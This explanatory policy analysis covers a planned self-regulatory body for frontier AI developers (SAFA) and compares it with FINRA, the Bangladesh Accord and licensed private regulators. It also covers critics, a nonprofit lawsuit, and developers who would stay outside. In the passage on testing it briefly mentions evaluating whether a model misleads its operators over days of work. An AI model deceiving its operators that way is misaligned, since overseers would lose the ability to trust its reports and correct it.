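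Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body. They discussed the idea before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay.

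On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. The most complete public account is 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's reporting in Chinese. SAFA would:

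- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

The third function could help most with the Seoul commitments, which are full of phrases such as "as appropriate" that each company now interprets for itself. The fourth would fill a gap in the White House accord, which requires auditors but doesn't specify what qualifications they need.

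The working group has discussed these people for chief executive, chair and other senior posts: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list.

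The list looks deliberately balanced politically, and the scientists are well qualified. But Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and METR is the kind of organisation SAFA would accredit. Either would need to give up a role or stay out of some decisions.

Part of the working group doubts that CAISI, the government tester, has the resources for all the testing that frontier models will need. Some members want SAFA to add its own tests, but the group had not decided how the two bodies would divide the work. CAISI can draw on secret information about weapons, which a private body would struggle to replace. SAFA might be more useful for slow, expensive tests that need no secret information, such as checking whether a model misleads its operators over several days of work.

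The companies had also not decided who must join. The working group didn't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, though later rounds might include them if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation.

Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without penalties, a body with SAFA's four functions would only be a standards body. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that SAFA would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

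By early December 2026 there was no reliable public sign that SAFA had started. A news aggregator carried a claim that the companies had formally launched it in early October, but neither the three companies nor any established news outlet supported it. On 2 December, Axios reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's essay (reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026). SAFA is therefore best treated as a plan, though its founders could still meet their timetable.

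### FINRA

The three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees about 3,300 American brokerage firms and the more than 600,000 people registered to work for them. The firms fund it, but people from outside the industry must outnumber industry members on its board.

FINRA has all the powers in the table. The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules, sends examiners to each firm at least once every four years, and can fine, suspend or expel firms that break them. In June 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million over system failures and misleading information, the largest penalty in FINRA's history.

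A firm that disputes a charge gets a hearing before a professional officer and, usually, two people from the industry. It can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates the securities markets, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and it can change them.

Congress allowed brokers to form supervised associations in 1938 but did not require such firms to join one until 1983. In between, the law let an association's members give one another discounts that they denied to outsiders, so a firm that wanted to help sell new shares had a good reason to join. Governments could take a similar path with AI by giving members of an industry body some advantage, such as a quicker route to public contracts, before making membership compulsory.

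Government supervision doesn't guarantee that a self-regulatory body works. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but missed the enormous fraud he ran there until December 2008. Most of the fraud was in an advisory business outside FINRA's authority. The SEC had authority over that business but also missed the fraud, despite repeated warnings.

Supervision may still be legally required. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much unsupervised power Congress can give a private body. If Congress made SAFA membership compulsory, it would probably have to put a federal agency in charge of supervising SAFA, and no agency now has that job for AI. As planned, SAFA would do the same kind of work as FINRA, but without the compulsory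 membership and supervision that make FINRA's decisions hard to ignore.

### The Bangladesh Accord

A private body can bind its members without such a law if they sign contracts that someone else can enforce. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and two international trade union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which ran for five years. It worked like this:

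1. Each brand named the factories that supplied it and paid up to $500,000 a year towards the scheme.
2. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found.
3. Each factory got a list of repairs with deadlines, and the brands had to make sure it could afford them.
4. If a factory refused, every brand in the scheme had to stop buying from it.
5. If a brand broke its own promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the result.

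A group of mainly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, objected to the legal risk and set up a parallel scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Unions were not parties to it and could not bring such a claim.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Brands | More than 200 | Fewer than 30 |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 650 still active at the end |
| Repairs completed | About 85% of the hazards found in first inspections, by spring 2018 | 93% of required repairs, by late 2018 |
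| Factories that had finished their lists | Fewer than 200 | 428 |

The Alliance had less legal force than the Accord but reported better repair figures. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the Alliance reported several months later, counted only "material" repairs when it judged whether a factory had finished, and left factories it had suspended out of the total. Several hundred factories also supplied brands in both schemes, so the Alliance benefited from repairs that the Accord had required. Still, the figures do not support the claim that binding contracts made factories repair faster.

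Under both schemes, factories risked losing many customers at once, which probably frightened their owners more than any clause in a brand's contract.

The contracts let unions take a brand to arbitration if it fell behind. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands they accused of failing to get their suppliers to make repairs in time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. The Alliance's members faced nothing comparable. The Alliance closed in 2018 as planned, while most of the Accord's large brands signed a successor agreement, a version of which now covers Pakistan.

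The Accord also had limits that an AI body would share. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory in the scheme, and killed 13 people. The Accord's engineers had not been checking boilers, because the agreement covered only fire, electrical and structural safety. Bangladesh had no formal power to overrule the Accord, but its courts and government pressed it to leave, and in 2020 the Accord handed its local work to a new council that included the factory owners.

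SAFA would need a party to play the unions' role, because three rivals who all want to release models quickly have little reason to take one another to arbitration. Each company could sign a contract with an independent non-profit, promising to give an accredited laboratory 30 days to test every new model before release. If a company released a model after ten days, the non-profit could ask an arbitrator to order the missing tests and a payment. The company could not escape by resigning if the contract ran for a fixed term.

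The Accord also drew strength from its members being customers who could discipline their suppliers, which is harder to copy because SAFA's members would be disciplining themselves. Large buyers of AI, such as banks and cloud companies, could agree to use only models that had passed, but a joint refusal to buy would raise the competition problems already described. A government could set the same condition for its own purchases without needing permission.

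### Putting the law behind an industry body

Several proposals would combine an industry's expertise with legal force. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modeled on FINRA, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar.

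Going without a supervisor was not the first choice of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more, according to 李.

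California is trying another design. The governor recently signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. The expert recommendations he published on 18 November go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing from training onwards, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. The legislature would have to turn most of these proposals into law.

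*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that a government decide what level of safety it wants and license several private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of them, and the government would revoke the licence of any regulator that got poor results. Competition could make these regulators quicker and more inventive than a government office, but it could also make them lenient, since the companies choose whom to pay. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis and gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities. The government would also have to notice poor results in time, which is difficult when the aim is to prevent a rare catastrophe.

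Amodei now also wants legislation. His outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, lists five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic intends to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, which suggests how far it is willing to go alone.

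Under such a law, SAFA could be one of the licensed testers or the body that accredits them. Under Amodei's plan, companies would stay liable for harm even if they met the new requirements, so a clean report from an industry body would not protect them from lawsuits.

### Rules that protect the leaders

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, argues that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he accepts that the risks are real. He wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. According to The Straits Times, he also compared the leading companies' cooperation to a cartel.

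David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made the argument more precisely in reply to Amodei's November plan. He wrote that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If an evaluation cost $5 million per model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on each evaluation, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%.

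Both men have their own interests, since Cohere competes with SAFA's founders and Sacks is an investor as well as an adviser. But the founders have interests too. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. New York does this with a $500 million revenue threshold. SAFA could use a capability threshold instead, which would exempt a business with a custom model for reading invoices. This answers Sacks's objection quite well but Gomez's only partly, because SAFA's founders would still choose the benchmarks. A biological test would cover few models built for businesses, but a broad test of coding ability might cover many.

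An exemption can also hurt the company that gets it. If banks start asking for models that have passed SAFA's tests, a developer whose models SAFA doesn't evaluate can't offer one. SAFA could prevent this by testing any model on request, with fees based on revenue, and by giving non-members seats on the committee that chooses the benchmarks.

FINRA's history gives the critics some support. It had about 5,000 member firms in 2007 and has since lost roughly a third of them. Small brokers often blame the cost of compliance, but the financial crisis and the collapse of trading commissions also drove many firms out, and nobody has cleanly separated these effects.

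### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Critics also argue that companies shouldn't police themselves at all when the public bears the risk. When news of the planned body came out, Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding rules instead of voluntary standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026). Two months later, four nonprofits went to court. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* identifies them as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

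On 12 November 2026 the plaintiffs sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, arguing that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want the judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. The judge had issued no order when these accounts appeared.

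Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* quotes the complaint's argument that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". This is roughly true. Brokers and nuclear operators run strong industry bodies, but a government agency backs each one. Responsible Care, which began without penalties, had a poor record on pollution.

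Defenders of SAFA can reply that the realistic alternative in late 2026 is no federal rule. Tam's *United States* reports that members of both parties have proposed mandatory audits, incident reports and powers to shut systems down, but none of these bills has become law. An industry body could start within months and would at least produce tests and accredited auditors that a later law could use. The risk is that it delays legislation, as the carmakers' promise on automatic braking did.

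Amodei has conceded much of the nonprofits' point. He wrote in November that the "only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". According to InfoCom, he also argued that one company going back on its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

The lawsuit may not get far. A private plaintiff can use this California law only if it has lost money or property, though the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting its resources to fight the practice it is challenging. A judge would then have to decide what "more capable" means, and OpenAI's different biology scores for the same weights showed how difficult that is. An order against five companies would leave every other developer free to continue.

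State governments are trying similar tactics. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the court in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states sued the company in October over harm to users, and asked for an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded to Florida that policies should "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". This is also a good argument against an industry body with only three members.

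### The companies outside

In the earlier two-firm example, a third firm that refused every safeguard eliminated most of what the other two gained by cooperating. Outsiders matter just as much to SAFA, but they are outside for different reasons.

**Meta** is the easiest to reach. The White House accord already requires it to hire an outside auditor, and it could choose one accredited by SAFA without joining SAFA. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute described Meta's safety framework as the only one with thresholds based on outcomes, but thought that the framework set the trigger for safeguards too high and did not make clear who makes the decisions. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that company frameworks in general "have weak teeth", including those of SAFA's three founders. If SAFA set a firm standard, other companies would therefore have to change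 as well as Meta.

**Smaller developers** mostly build models well below the frontier, so a body concerned with catastrophic risk can reasonably leave them alone for now. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and a company of a hundred people may be able to build in 2028 what only the leaders can build today. A rule based on capability rather than revenue would cover that company, provided somebody tested its models.

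**Open-weight models** are a harder case. Nobody can recall published weights, so only a test before release can stop an unsafe model from spreading. That is a good reason to include these models in the first round. After release, anyone with the skill to modify the model can act as a developer, and SAFA can't admit or punish people it doesn't know about. It could ask model-hosting sites to refuse versions that fail a test, but copies would still circulate elsewhere.

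SAFA's founders also disagree about open weights. In July 2026 most of the largest AI companies signed a letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting open-weight models, but Anthropic did not (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). If Anthropic pushed for strict tests, developers of open models would suspect it of using SAFA against a cheaper competitor. They would find the same tests easier to accept from a body in which they had votes.

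Chinese companies are the least likely to join a body that three American rivals control, particularly while those rivals accuse some of them of copying models. But in December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with the Chinese government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about what the models can do. The text resembles the Seoul best-practice list, but it appears to have no equivalent of the Seoul promise to set thresholds and hold back a model that exceeds them.

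Publication has lagged behind these promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists no safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai did disclose more about its risk assessments that year.

Chinese developers also answer to a regulator at home. Since August 2023, many public chatbots in China have had to pass a security assessment and register before they launch. The assessment has focused on forbidden content, so a model could pass it and still give useful help with a pathogen. The government clearly has the power to add a test for this.

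American bodies could influence Chinese companies through access to customers, as the Accord did with factories in Bangladesh and FINRA does with foreign brokers who want American clients. A Chinese company that sells to American banks might accept a test to keep those customers, but this pressure wouldn't work on a company that gives its model weights away, because it has no sales to lose.

SAFA could still publish its less sensitive tests and methods for the Chinese alliance to use, without anyone having to join. Each side could then run the same tests on its own, but would have little reason to trust the other's results until an observer both accepted had watched the testing. Governments are better placed than rival companies to arrange for such an observer. The White House took a first step in September by agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
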